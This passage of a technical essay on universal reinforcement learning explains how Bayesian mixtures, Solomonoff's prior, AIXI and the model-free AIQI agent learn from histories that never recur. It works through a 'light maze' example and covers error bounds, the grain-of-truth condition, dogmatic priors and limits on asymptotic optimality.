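where θ(h, a)(e) is the probability of percept e. By Bayes' rule, the agent's new beliefs are proportional to the prior times this expression. Each factor of the expression involves a single pair of history and action, and no history appears in two factors. The new beliefs are therefore still a product. The factors for the t pairs that the agent has visited have changed, and all the others are exactly what they were.

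Every history the agent can still reach is longer than those it has already acted on, so its factors haven't changed. The agent therefore still has the beliefs it started with about what its actions will do in every future situation. It could have calculated its whole policy before the first step, because new percepts move it along the tree without changing what it expects to find on the remaining branches.

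In the light maze, suppose the agent has opened the left door after red ten times and received nine rewards, and that its prior treats every payoff probability between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. If the prior has an independent payoff probability for each history, the agent assigns probability 1/2 to a reward from the left door after the next red light. If all histories share one payoff probability for the left door after red, the agent assigns (9 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.83. The data are the same in both cases, and the predictions differ because the second prior connects the histories.

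The independent prior leads to very definite predictions, even though it seems to express ignorance. It gives every sequence of twenty rewards the same probability, about one in a million, whether or not the sequence follows the rule of the maze. An agent certain that the rewards were fair coin flips would make the same predictions.

A learner in an ordinary finite MDP can treat its states as unrelated, as UCRL2 does in its confidence intervals, and still learn as long as it keeps returning to them. Treating situations as unrelated prevents learning only when they also never recur. A universal agent's situations never recur, so it can learn only if its beliefs connect different situations.

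A result about episodes leads to the same conclusion. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) considers environments that split into independent episodes, such as unrelated chess games. He shows that if the agent knows the environment's probabilities, its best action in one episode depends only on what has happened in that episode. This is sensible for a player who already knows the rules, but suppose the player doesn't know them and has a prior that treats each game's rules as unrelated to those of every other game. The predictions averaged over this prior also split into independent episodes, so the same theorem applies. The player ignores all earlier games and has to learn chess from the beginning each time. To carry anything over, it must give some weight to the possibility that the next game has the same rules.

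In the shorter paper of 2000, Hutter lets a universal agent assume nothing about its environment "besides that there exists some exploitable structure at all". The derivation shows that the agent's prior must also favour some kinds of structure over others. The light maze has plenty of structure, but an agent with independent beliefs would never exploit any of it.

### Hidden states may recur

One might object that hidden states can recur even though the agent's history never does. The light maze has about a dozen hidden states, and the environment returns to them repeatedly as the history grows. If the future depends only on the hidden state, the agent can learn from each return.

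An agent could learn by revisiting states if it knew when it had returned to one. If it knows the transition and percept probabilities, it can calculate its belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given the history. As Hasinoff explains, the belief state is a sufficient statistic. In the light maze, it reduces all the histories that end at the doors to two cases, one for each colour of the last light. But the calculation requires the probabilities that the agent is trying to learn. Without them, the agent doesn't know which histories to group together. There are 2 to the power of 1.07 billion ways to divide the histories of ten trials into two labelled groups, and the agent has experienced only one of those histories.

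Belief states don't always recur, even when the agent knows the model. Suppose the rule of the maze flips without notice in about one trial in a hundred. There are still only two possible rules, but each reward now gives a little noisy evidence about which is in force, so the agent's probability for the original rule depends on the whole sequence of rewards and can take a new value after almost every trial. This fits Hasinoff's observation that treating beliefs as states turns a finite POMDP into an MDP with a continuous range of states.

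An agent that assumes its environment has at most a dozen hidden states rules out most of the ways the environment could behave, so evidence from one history affects its beliefs about others. This makes learning possible even though the agent can't observe the hidden states. State abstraction methods, which group histories into states, have to find the grouping from data.

### Priors that connect states

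A comment on *How important are MDPs for AGI safety* raises a more serious objection to the view that MDPs are the problem. The commenter agrees that an algorithm with something like a uniform prior over transition probabilities can't learn about a state without visiting it. But if an agent has a more structured prior over MDPs, visiting one state can also provide information about states it has never seen. The commenter cites a regret bound by Osband and Van Roy that grows with a measure of the dimension of the hypothesis set, which can be far smaller than the number of states and actions.

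In the light maze, adding the colours of the previous ten lights to the state raises the number of payoff probabilities from four to 4,096. An agent that treats them as unrelated needs at least 757,760 trials to sample each one 185 times. If its prior allows the payoffs to depend only on the current light, about 740 trials give the same precision. By then the agent has visited at most 740 of the 4,096 combinations, but it can predict the payoff in all of them.

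The tree of histories is itself an MDP with infinitely many states that never recur. An agent can still learn in it if its prior relates these states to one another. The obstacle to learning is the assumption that unvisited states are unrelated to visited ones.

The commenter says the faster learning depends on the environment really being of the kind the prior describes. An agent certain that only the current light matters would do badly in the maze where the colour a hundred trials earlier also matters, and no amount of data would change that belief.

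Hutter's own proposal keeps complete histories as states and changes the prior. The agent predicts with a mixture of all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. In a later version of the shorter paper, Hutter claims that the time-limited form of this agent is the first learning algorithm to generalise without "specific assumptions" such as the Markov property, observability or a similarity relation. The word "specific" is essential because a preference for short programs is also an assumption about how histories are connected. A short program can't list a separate outcome for each of a billion histories, so it has to apply the same rules to many of them.

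## Learning by weighing hypotheses about the whole environment

A hypothesis about the whole environment gives a probability for every percept after every history, including histories the agent will never have. Each percept therefore tests all of the agent's hypotheses at once, and the result also applies to its predictions for situations it hasn't met yet. The agent can thus learn from a single history that never repeats.

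### The mixture and its weights

Suppose the agent considers a countable class of environments and gives each environment ν a prior weight w(ν) greater than 0, with all the weights adding up to 1. The mixture, written ξ, averages their predictions:

ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

The sum runs over every environment in the class, and ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is the product of the probabilities that ν gives to the t percepts in turn. Once the agent has received these percepts, Bayes' rule replaces each prior weight with a posterior weight:

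w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) / ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ).

An environment gains weight if it gave the percepts a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave them a lower one. The mixture's next prediction is the average of the environments' predictions, weighted by the posterior. The agent's choice of actions is not evidence for any environment, because the policy's probabilities cancel from the numerator and denominator of Bayes' rule.

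If the agent receives a percept that a deterministic environment rules out, that environment's weight drops to 0. Leike notes that an unlikely percept only lowers the weight of a stochastic environment. A weight that starts at 0 stays there whatever the agent perceives, because each update multiplies the existing weight.

An agent can follow Bayes' rule and still learn nothing if its beliefs about each history are independent of its beliefs about every other history. Weighing hypotheses therefore helps only if each hypothesis applies the same rule to many histories.

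### Two rules for the light maze

Suppose the agent knows everything about the light maze except which door goes with which colour. Under rule A, which is the true one, the left door is correct after red and the right door after green. Rule B is the reverse. The agent gives each rule a prior weight of 1/2.

When the agent opens the door that is correct under rule A, a reward has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B. Getting a reward therefore multiplies the odds of A against B by 9, and getting nothing divides them by 9. The effects are reversed for the other door. The lights and the grey corridor leave the odds unchanged because both rules give them the same probabilities.

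Three trials that all favour rule A raise its odds from even to 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 to 1, a probability of about 99.86%. Even if all three trials began with a red light, the agent then also knows which door to open after a green one. A table with separate entries for the two colours would contain no information about what to do after green.

Each trial has a one in ten chance of favouring the wrong rule, so the probability that the agent prefers rule B is 2.8% after three trials and 0.9% after five. Both doors distinguish the rules equally well, so further trials correct the mistake whichever door the agent opens.

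Counting visits takes much longer. An agent that knows nothing about the payoffs needs at least 56 trials to learn which door is better after each colour, at the confidence used earlier, and at least 740 to estimate all four payoffs to within 0.1. The agent with two rules is faster because it already knows what the payoff probabilities are, that only the latest light matters, and that one of its two rules is true.

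This knowledge is harmful if it is wrong. Suppose that each door gives a reward half the time, whatever the light. Every result still multiplies the odds by 9 or 1/9, now with equal probability, so the odds drift at random. After 100 trials, one rule is ahead by about eight results on average. A lead of eight corresponds to odds of 43 million to 1, so the agent would be almost certain of a false rule.

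A larger class of hypotheses makes the agent slower but safer. If the agent gives equal weight to every possible payoff probability for each door after each colour, its estimate after k rewards in n visits is (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is close to the observed frequency. For this class, weighing hypotheses therefore amounts to counting visits and rewards.

Other classes lie between these extremes and contain many definite rules. With one of them, an agent can solve the variant of the maze that depends on the light a hundred trials earlier, where matching recent experience failed. Suppose the agent considers 200 rules, which compare the current light with the light k trials earlier, for k from 1 to 100, and make the left door correct either when the colours match or when they differ. Once the agent has seen a hundred earlier lights, each trial tests all 200 rules. A wrong rule picks the correct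 door about half the time, so each result provides about 0.53 bits of information on average about which rule is true. Identifying one of 200 equally likely rules takes about 7.6 bits. After roughly 14 trials the true rule typically has as much weight as all the others together, and after roughly 27 it has 99% of the total weight.

### A bound on the total prediction error

The same reasoning bounds the mixture's error for any countable class of environments. Suppose the true environment μ is in the class and has prior weight w. The error at each step is the sum, over every possible percept, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability. The expected total error over the agent's entire life is at most ln(1/w).

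1. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w times the true probability. So ξ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) is at least w · μ(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) for every sequence of percepts, and the logarithm of the ratio μ/ξ never exceeds ln(1/w).
2. Both probabilities are products of one-step predictions, so the logarithm of their ratio is a sum with one term per step. The expected value of each term, given the history so far, is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted distribution at that step, a standard measure of how wrong a prediction is. The expected sum of these divergences is therefore at most ln(1/w), however many steps the agent takes.
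3. At every step, the squared error is no larger than the divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, the divergence is at least half the square of the sum of the absolute differences. The differences add up to 0, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, and this keeps the sum of their squares at or below the same quantity.

Written out, with E for the average over the histories that the policy and μ produce, the result is

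E[ Σ over steps t of Σ over percepts e of (μ(e | h, aₜ) − ξ(e | h, aₜ))² ] ≤ ln(1/w),

where h is the history just before step t.

With two equally likely rules in the light maze, the bound on the expected total squared error is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the actual value is about 0.29. If the true environment has a 20-bit program and a prior weight of 2⁻²⁰, the bound is 20 · ln 2, or about 13.9. The expected number of steps with a squared error above 0.01 is then at most about 1,390.

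This bound depends on the prior weight of the true hypothesis, not on the number of states or possible histories. That weight replaces the number of state-action pairs in the bounds for tabular learners. Doubling the number of equally likely hypotheses adds only ln 2 to the bound on the total error.

Leike gives a simpler version for deterministic environments, stated for sequences of symbols. Suppose the predictor always guesses the symbol that has the highest probability under the mixture. Whenever it is wrong, the actual symbol had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the sequence so far falls by at least half. This probability can never fall below w, so with w = 2⁻²⁰ the predictor makes at most 20 mistakes, however long the sequence.

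In a noisy environment, even an informed predictor, which uses the true probabilities, keeps making mistakes. Leike bounds the mixture's expected number of additional mistakes by 2D + 2√(2DE), where D is the total divergence and E is the informed predictor's expected number of mistakes. If D is 13.9 and E is 1,000, the mixture is expected to make at most about 360 more mistakes. If E is a million, it is expected to make at most about 1% more.

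Bad luck is also unlikely to reduce the true environment's weight by much. The ratio ξ/μ starts at 1, and its expected value after the next percept always equals its current value. This makes it a martingale, and by a standard inequality for martingales, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. The true environment's weight therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its starting value. By contrast, the agent that treated its first few frequencies as certain could abandon the better door forever after two unlucky trials.

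The bound doesn't determine when the errors occur. Leike shows that, even for a simple computable sequence, the probability that a universal mixture assigns to the correct next symbol approaches 1 more slowly than any computable function. The total error is small, but no algorithm can calculate a time after which the remaining errors are below a chosen size.

### Solomonoff's prior and the AIXI rule

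The bound requires the true environment to be in the class, so a universal agent needs a very large class. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior that covers every computable possibility. Imagine a universal computer that reads its program from a tape filled by coin flips. A particular program of |p| bits appears on the tape with a probability of 2^(−|p|). Solomonoff's probability for a string x is the probability that the computer's output begins with x:

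M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x.

Leike relates this to Ockham's preference for simple explanations, because short programs contribute most, and to Epicurus's advice to keep all the explanations that agree with the evidence, because every program that fits the data contributes something. M is also a mixture in the earlier sense, with weights proportional to 2^(−K(ν)), where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest description of ν. For an agent, the programs read actions and print percepts.

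Some programs stop printing, so M's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Leike proves that rescaling them to add up to 1 never lowers the probability of any string, so the first step of the error bound still holds.

The length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. Any universal computer can simulate any other using a fixed interpreter, so changing computers alters K by at most a constant, though that constant may be large. If the new computer needs a 1,000-bit interpreter, the bound for the 20-bit environment can rise from 13.9 to about 707. Leike concludes that any finite-time guarantee must depend on the choice of computer.

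Hutter builds AIXI by taking the formula for the best action in a known environment and replacing the environment's probabilities with those of the universal mixture. After history h, with planning up to step m, AIXI takes the action

aₜ = argmax(aₜ) Σ(eₜ) max(aₜ₊₁) Σ(eₜ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ] · ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ).

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- ξ(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ) is the mixture's probability for a possible future, given the history and a sequence of actions. It equals Σ w(ν | h) · ν(eₜ…eₘ | h, aₜ…aₘ), so every environment contributes in proportion to its posterior weight.
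- γₜrₜ + … + γₘrₘ is the discounted reward in that future.
- Σ(eₘ) adds up over the possible last percepts, which gives the expected reward for a particular last action.
- max(aₘ) selects the best last action for each way the future could have gone up to then. The alternating sums and maxima repeat this for every earlier step.
- argmax(aₜ) returns the first action of the best plan. The agent takes it, receives a real percept and repeats the whole calculation.

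With an endless life, the rule is the limit as m grows. The discount weights make sure that this limit exists.

Each maximum comes after the sum over the previous percept, so the plan accounts for what the agent will have learned by then. A percept that distinguishes two environments is valuable if it improves later choices. In the light maze with two rules, after three results in favour of rule A and another red light, the expected reward under the mixture is 0.899 for the left door and 0.101 for the right. Both doors provide the same information and lead to the same next trial, so the agent opens the left one.

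### What converges

The error bound concerns one percept at a time, whereas a plan depends on long stretches of the future. Leike applies to mixtures a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins proved in 1962, which covers the entire future. Suppose the mixture gives the true environment positive weight and the agent follows a policy π. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the probabilities that the mixture and the true environment assign to any future event under π goes to zero.

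This includes events that no finite amount of data could verify. In Leike's example, a learner that observes a series of objects in a world where all ravens are black becomes increasingly certain that a non-black raven will never appear.

The value of a policy is the average of a quantity between 0 and 1, so two environments whose probabilities for the future never differ by more than d give the policy values that differ by at most d. Write V(π, h, ν) for the value of π after h if the environment were ν. It follows that

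V(π, h, ξ) − V(π, h, μ) → 0 with probability 1,

where h is the history that π itself produces in μ.

The agent's predictions and values converge on-policy. Suppose the light maze had a third door that the agent never opens. Environments that differ only in what that door does assign the same probability to every percept the agent receives, so their weights stay in the same proportions forever, and the estimated value of opening the door may remain wrong. The posterior also may not single out the true environment, since any environment that matches the true one along the agent's path can keep its share of the weight.

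The theorem means that AIXI eventually estimates correctly how much reward its own policy will bring, but another policy might still bring more. Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but Leike later showed that a badly chosen prior can keep it from ever trying a better policy.

### AIQI, a universal agent without a model of the environment

AIXI is model-based because it predicts percepts and plans with its predictions. Most practical reinforcement learning methods, such as Q-learning, are model-free and learn the values of actions directly. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) combine model-free learning with universal hypotheses. They present their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), as the first model-free agent with a proof of near-optimality in general environments.

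AIQI's hypotheses concern only returns. The H-step return at step t is the discounted reward over the next H steps,

R = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + … + γ^(H−1) rₜ₊H₋₁),

where the factor 1 − γ keeps it between 0 and 1. AIQI rounds R down to one of M evenly spaced levels, 0, 1/M, 2/M and so on, which gives a number z. A return-predictor is a rule that takes a history and an action and gives a probability for each level. AIQI keeps a mixture of return-predictors and updates their weights by Bayes' rule whenever a return becomes known.

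AIQI needs enough levels to distinguish the returns of different actions. At the doors of the light maze, with γ = 0.9 and H = 5, the return is 0.1 if the chosen door gives a reward and 0 if it doesn't. AIQI can tell these returns apart with ten levels, but with nine, both round down to 0, so it could not learn which door is better from any amount of experience.

Returns arrive late, which complicates the updates. A Bayesian sequence predictor would normally receive each action followed by its return and then its percept. But the previous action's return includes rewards that the agent hasn't received yet, so the last H − 1 returns would be missing. Kim and Lee therefore insert a return only at every N-th step, where N is at least H, and alternate among N separate mixtures.

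Suppose H is 5 and N is 8. The mixture used at step 100 has a sequence that contains the returns of steps 92, 84, 76 and so on. The return of step 92 covers the rewards of steps 92 to 96, which the agent has already received. Step 101 uses a different mixture, with the returns of steps 93, 85, 77 and so on. Every mixture can use the full record of actions and percepts, but each learns from only one return in eight.

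To choose an action, AIQI calculates the expected return of each one,

Q̂(h, a) = Σ z · ψ(z | h, a),

where ψ is the prediction of the mixture in charge. With probability 1 − τ it takes the action with the highest Q̂, and with probability τ it picks one at random. It doesn't simulate the environment or plan ahead.

Like Q-learning, AIQI makes estimates for pairs of situation and action, but it doesn't depend on revisiting situations. A return-predictor applies to all histories, so one observed return changes the estimates for histories the agent has yet to reach. AIQI doesn't model the environment, but it still needs a prior that connects different histories, in this case a prior over rules about returns.

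### Why AIQI becomes nearly optimal

Kim and Lee prove that, for any margin ε above 0, suitable settings make AIQI strongly asymptotically ε-optimal. With probability 1, the gap between the optimal value and AIQI's value from its current history eventually stays below ε, or at worst approaches it. The settings must satisfy

τ ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10, M ≥ 10/(ε(1 − γ)), γ^H ≤ ε(1 − γ)/10, and N ≥ H + log(ε/5)/log(γ).

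The proof begins with the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, which shows that the predicted returns converge to the true ones along the agent's path. Random exploration extends this to paths the agent might have taken. It gives every action a probability of at least τ divided by the number of actions, so every short sequence of actions also has some minimum probability. If the predictions after such a sequence were badly wrong, the predictions for the agent's own future would be wrong too, but those have already converged.

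This step is why N is larger than H. A situation k steps ahead can be covered only if the mixture responsible for that step already has all its returns, which is true only for k up to N − H. In the example with H = 5 and N = 8, the last return the mixture for step 103 needs is from step 95, and it is complete after step 99. The mixture for step 104 needs the return from step 96, which also includes the reward of step 100.

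Once the predictions are accurate, the action with the highest estimate is nearly the best single action if AIQI follows its own policy afterwards. To get from good single actions to a good policy, Kim and Lee show that the gap to the optimal policy is at most the loss from the current action plus γ times the expected gap one step later, after the action whose value under AIQI falls furthest short of its optimal value. Applying this bound L = N − H + 1 times leaves a sum of small one-step losses and a remainder of at most γ^L. Finally, they divide ε into five equal shares, for rounding, cutting off the return, exploration, the remainder and prediction error.

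In the light maze with γ = 0.9, guessing at the doors instead of choosing well lowers the value by slightly less than 0.1. A margin of 0.1 would therefore allow the agent to guess forever. For a margin of 0.01, the theorem requires at least 10,000 levels, returns of 88 steps and 147 mixtures, and allows at most one exploratory action in 10,000 steps. The theorem gives no bound on how long learning takes.

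The same method of proof improves on an earlier result for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own behaviour and the environment's, and uses the predicted values instead of planning. Catt and colleagues proposed Self-AIXI in 2023 and proved it optimal under an additional assumption about actions the agent doesn't take. Kim and Lee add random exploration to Self-AIXI and prove asymptotic ε-optimality without that assumption.

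### What AIQI cannot learn from another agent's history

AIQI learns the value of its actions under its own policy. If it takes over after a long history that another policy produced, its estimates describe that policy's returns and can lead it to the wrong action.

Kim and Lee construct an example made of short episodes. An agent that takes action 1 at every step of an episode gets a reward of 1 at the end. If it starts with action 1 and later takes any other action, it gets 0, and if it starts with a different action, it gets a small reward δ. Suppose δ is 0.3 and the previous policy completed the full sequence in only 15% of the episodes it started with action 1. AIQI then estimates an average final reward of 0.15 for starting with action 1 and 0.3 for starting with anything else. It therefore starts with a different action and misses the reward of 1, although the history contains many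 episodes that earned it.

A policy is self-optimizing for a class of environments if its value approaches the optimum along histories generated by another given policy. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for a given class and source of histories, AIXI is too. Kim and Lee's example shows that AIQI can fail where a self-optimizing policy exists, even if a small margin of error is allowed.

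Q-learning would also do better here. Its update uses the value of the best next action instead of the action the earlier policy took, so it would find the reward of 1 from the same data if it had a separate state for each position and record within an episode. In this respect, AIQI is closer to the on-policy methods that average complete returns.

The near-optimality theorem for AIQI is unaffected, because in its setting AIQI generates its own history. As AIQI's later actions improve, the returns for starting with action 1 improve too. But an agent that must learn from records of someone else's behaviour can't rely on this improvement.

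### Experiments with a computable version

Kim and Lee also tested AIQI-CTW, a computable version that replaces the universal class with context tree weighting. This is an efficient method that mixes predictors based on the last few bits of the history, up to a maximum depth. They compared AIQI-CTW with MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that uses the same method to predict percepts and then plans by simulation.

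The tests used three small environments. The first was rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that repeated rock after winning with it and otherwise played at random. The second was Kuhn poker, a two-player game with three cards in which each player sees only one. The third was a 4 × 4 grid in which the agent had to find a goal.

| Setting | Rock-paper-scissors | Kuhn poker | 4 × 4 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
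| Length of return H, equal to the period N | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Levels of return M | 9 | 9 | 13 |
| Maximum depth in bits, both agents | 32 | 42 | 96 |
| Simulations per action, MC-AIXI-CTW | 200 | 200 | 40 |
| Steps, AIQI-CTW | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Steps, MC-AIXI-CTW | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

AIQI-CTW began by taking random actions at a rate of 0.999 and reduced this rate towards a floor of 0.01. Kim and Lee ran every experiment with eight random seeds. They plotted a moving average of the reward against computing time but gave no table of scores. In all three environments, they found that AIQI-CTW had the advantage for a limited amount of computing time.

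AIQI-CTW's advantage is in computing time, not in the number of steps needed to learn. It chooses actions much faster because it doesn't plan, so it can take many more steps in the same time. Kim and Lee also shortened the runs of MC-AIXI-CTW and, in the grid, reduced its simulations to keep the running time manageable. MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation.

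The experiments don't test the theorem either. They set N equal to H, which removes the extra steps that the proof requires. With only nine levels, the condition on M holds only if the margin ε is above 1, and every agent meets that margin because values lie between 0 and 1. The results do suggest that the approach can work in small problems with far coarser settings than the proof requires.

### The grain of truth

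All of these guarantees depend on a grain of truth, meaning that the prior gives positive weight to the true hypothesis. For AIXI, this requires the environment to be computable. AIXI itself is not computable, because it sums over all programs, so a world that contains a second AIXI is generally outside the class of environments it considers. As Leike observes, the theory makes the agent computationally more powerful than anything it can encounter.

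The error bound doesn't limit mistakes in such a world, because the true environment has a weight w of 0, which makes ln(1/w) infinite. Leike describes a sequence in which each bit is 0 if the predictor's probability for 0 is below 1/2, and 1 otherwise. A predictor that guesses the more likely bit is then wrong at every step, apart from ties. For Solomonoff's M, no program can print this sequence, because M would make only finitely many mistakes on any sequence that a program prints. A second agent could produce it by working out M's prediction and choosing the opposite bit, as a strong player would in a game of matching pennies.

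M can sometimes predict well even when the true environment is outside its class. In another of Leike's examples, a coin lands heads with a probability that no program can calculate. M contains no exact hypothesis for this coin, but it contains every rational probability, and some of these are arbitrarily close to the true one. M's predictions for the next tosses are accurate except in a fraction of steps that shrinks to zero. The opponent in matching pennies is harder to predict because its behaviour depends on the prediction itself and no fixed hypothesis in the class stays close to it.

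Real agents are computable, so a world full of them is in AIXI's class of hypotheses, but the problem still affects the real agents. An agent that weighs all programs up to some limit of running time needs more time than that limit allows, so its own class doesn't contain an equally capable opponent.

AIQI needs a stronger version of the condition than AIXI, whose class only has to contain the environment. AIQI's class must contain the true distribution of returns under AIQI's own policy, and this policy depends on the mixture over that same class. The difficulty therefore arises even if AIQI is the only agent in a computable world. The class of all computable return-predictors doesn't obviously satisfy the condition, because the mixture over them is not computable, so AIQI's behaviour may not be computable either. Kim and Lee point to this self-reference as a difference from AIXI.

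One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about the output of randomised programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which prevents the contradiction that would arise when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then does the opposite. In matching pennies, two players with access to the oracle can each correctly expect the other to choose each side with a probability of 1/2.

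Leike uses such an oracle to construct a class that contains all computable policies and the optimal policies of Bayesian agents with priors over that class. Kim and Lee apply the same idea to returns, using a class that contains every return-predictor that a program with the oracle can estimate. If such a program can also estimate the environment, then it can estimate AIQI's policy, and the class contains the true distribution of AIQI's returns. This requires AIQI to break ties between actions at random. Kim and Lee also show that if several AIQI agents each have a grain of truth about the world that includes the others, their policies converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a chosen margin by changing its policy.

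This makes the premise consistent, but it requires a device that no computer can fully implement. Some reflective oracles are limit computable, meaning a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on each answer, although the program can't determine when that has happened. In 2025, Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor studied limit-computable grains of truth for arbitrary computable games, whether or not the players know the rules. The same year, Meulemans and colleagues proposed a framework for several learning agents embedded in the world they predict, so each agent's hypotheses must include agents like itself.

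## Exploration and irreversible mistakes

A Bayesian agent with a grain of truth in its prior can learn to predict the results of following its own policy. It may still act badly, because it may never find out what its untried actions would have led to.

### An unopened door

Suppose the agent has learned the rule of the light maze, and the maze also has a third door. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to this door always giving a reward and 1/2 to it never giving one. Opening the door once would show which is true. If it always gives a reward, the agent gains 0.1 per trial on average from then on, because the correct ordinary door does so only nine times in ten. If it never gives a reward, the agent loses the 0.9 it could have expected in this trial.

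With γ = 0.9, a reward in the next trial counts for 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, of a reward in this one. The expected discounted total is 2.20 if the agent ignores the third door and 1.87 if it opens it once and then uses whichever door is better. A Bayesian agent therefore leaves the door shut. Because it learns nothing about the door, it does the same calculation in every later trial. If the door in fact always gives a reward, the agent misses one reward in ten forever, even though it predicts its own rewards accurately.

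The agent would open the door only if it thought the chance of a payoff was above 79%. For a more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, the threshold is 31%. Below these thresholds, leaving the door closed is correct on average over the two hypotheses but wrong in the world where the door pays off, and asymptotic optimality requires good behaviour in both worlds.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how far a prior can push this reluctance. They take any computable policy π, however poor, and construct a prior that makes a Bayesian agent follow it:

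1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture ξ.
2. Define an environment ν that gives percepts the same probabilities as ξ for as long as the agent acts as π would. After the first different action, the reward is 0 forever, which Leike and Hutter call hell.
3. Form a new mixture with weight 1/2 on ν and ε/2 on ξ. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε).

The new mixture still gives positive weight to every computable environment, so the grain of truth remains.

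Let π be the policy of always opening the left door of the light maze, regardless of the light, and let ε be 0.05. Then ν has weight 20/21 and ξ has weight 1/21. As long as the agent follows π, ν and ξ give every percept the same probability, so the odds stay at 20 to 1.

Suppose ξ predicts the maze perfectly and γ is 0.99. On a scale from 0 to 1, always opening the left door is worth about 0.10 and the best policy about 0.18. But the agent believes that, with probability 20/21, it will get nothing if it ever opens the right door. Opening the right door is therefore worth only about 0.18/21, or 0.009, so the agent keeps opening the left door and earns 0.5 per trial instead of 0.9.

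In the general proof, no value exceeds 1, so deviating from π is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever π's expected value under ξ is greater than ε, and deviates only when it would lose almost nothing by doing so. In a task that rewards correct predictions of bits, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent on a policy that gets one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. An agent that looks only one step ahead avoids this problem because it ignores later punishments.

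Leike later adapted the construction to classes that don't contain their own mixture. Each environment has a twin that behaves identically under π but sends every other policy to hell, and the prior gives the twin far more weight than the original.

Leike and Hutter accept the objection that the computers that generate these priors are unnatural, but nobody has a definition of "natural" that excludes them. One proposal is to accept a computer only if it and a reference computer can each simulate the other with a short program. Somebody still has to choose the reference computer, and the dogmatic computer can pass this test even when the reference is the ordinary one. With ε = 0.05, the dogmatic computer needs about five extra bits to simulate the ordinary one, and the program for the reverse direction is also short if π and the ordinary computer are simple.

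Dogmatic priors undermine the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. The claim rests on a score that averages an agent's value over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score under its own prior, but an AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible score under another. Leike and Hutter point out that a Bayesian agent avoids this kind of failure and becomes optimal in ergodic MDPs if its effective horizon grows without limit.

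### Kinds of asymptotic optimality

Orseau had already proved in 2010 that choosing a better prior can't solve the problem completely. The result concerns the gap gₜ = V\*(h) − V(π, h) at step t. Strong optimality requires that gₜ → 0 with probability 1. Weak optimality requires only that the average (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1, and optimality in mean requires that E[gₜ] → 0. Since the gap always lies between 0 and 1, optimality in mean is equivalent to the probability of a gap above any fixed positive margin going to 0.

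Suppose the gap is 1 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and 0 otherwise. Its average goes to 0, so the agent is weakly optimal. It isn't optimal in mean, because the expected gap is 1 at every power of 2. Now suppose instead that the steps are divided into blocks, each running from step 2ⁿ to step 2ⁿ⁺¹, and that, independently in each block, the gap is 1 throughout with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise. The expected gap goes to 0, so this agent is optimal in mean. It isn't weakly optimal, because the sum of 1/n is infinite, so the gap is 1 in infinitely many blocks, and by the end of each of those blocks it has been 1 for at least about half of all the steps so far.

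Hutter had conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) reports that Orseau proved no Bayesian agent with a fixed prior has this property. The proof relies on the fact that the agent eventually stops exploring in some environments. Another computable environment can be identical up to that point and along the path the agent then follows, but contain a large reward for something the agent no longer tries. The agent behaves the same way in both environments, so it misses the reward.

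This result surprised people because Bayesian agents are supposed to balance exploration and reward correctly, which they do on average over the prior. But as Leike and Hutter explain, an agent that discounts the future has to start collecting rewards early, when it still relies heavily on its prior. If it explores too little, it keeps the prior's biases.

### What no deterministic policy can do

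Lattimore and Hutter extended the negative result beyond Bayesian agents. They proved that if the discount function is computable, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in the class of all deterministic computable environments.

The proof uses γ = 0.99 and an environment with two actions. "Up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. If a strongly optimal policy is about to play down 29 times in a row, its value then is at most 0.375, below the best possible 0.5. It can therefore do this only finitely often, and the proof fixes a step T after the last such run.

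The second environment is identical until step T. From then on, the 29th down in a row and every later one give a reward of 1. The policy never plays 29 downs in a row after T, so it receives the same percepts as in the first environment and never discovers the difference. Its value stays at or below 0.5, while always playing down is worth at least 0.99²⁸, or about 0.755, so the gap never falls below 0.25.

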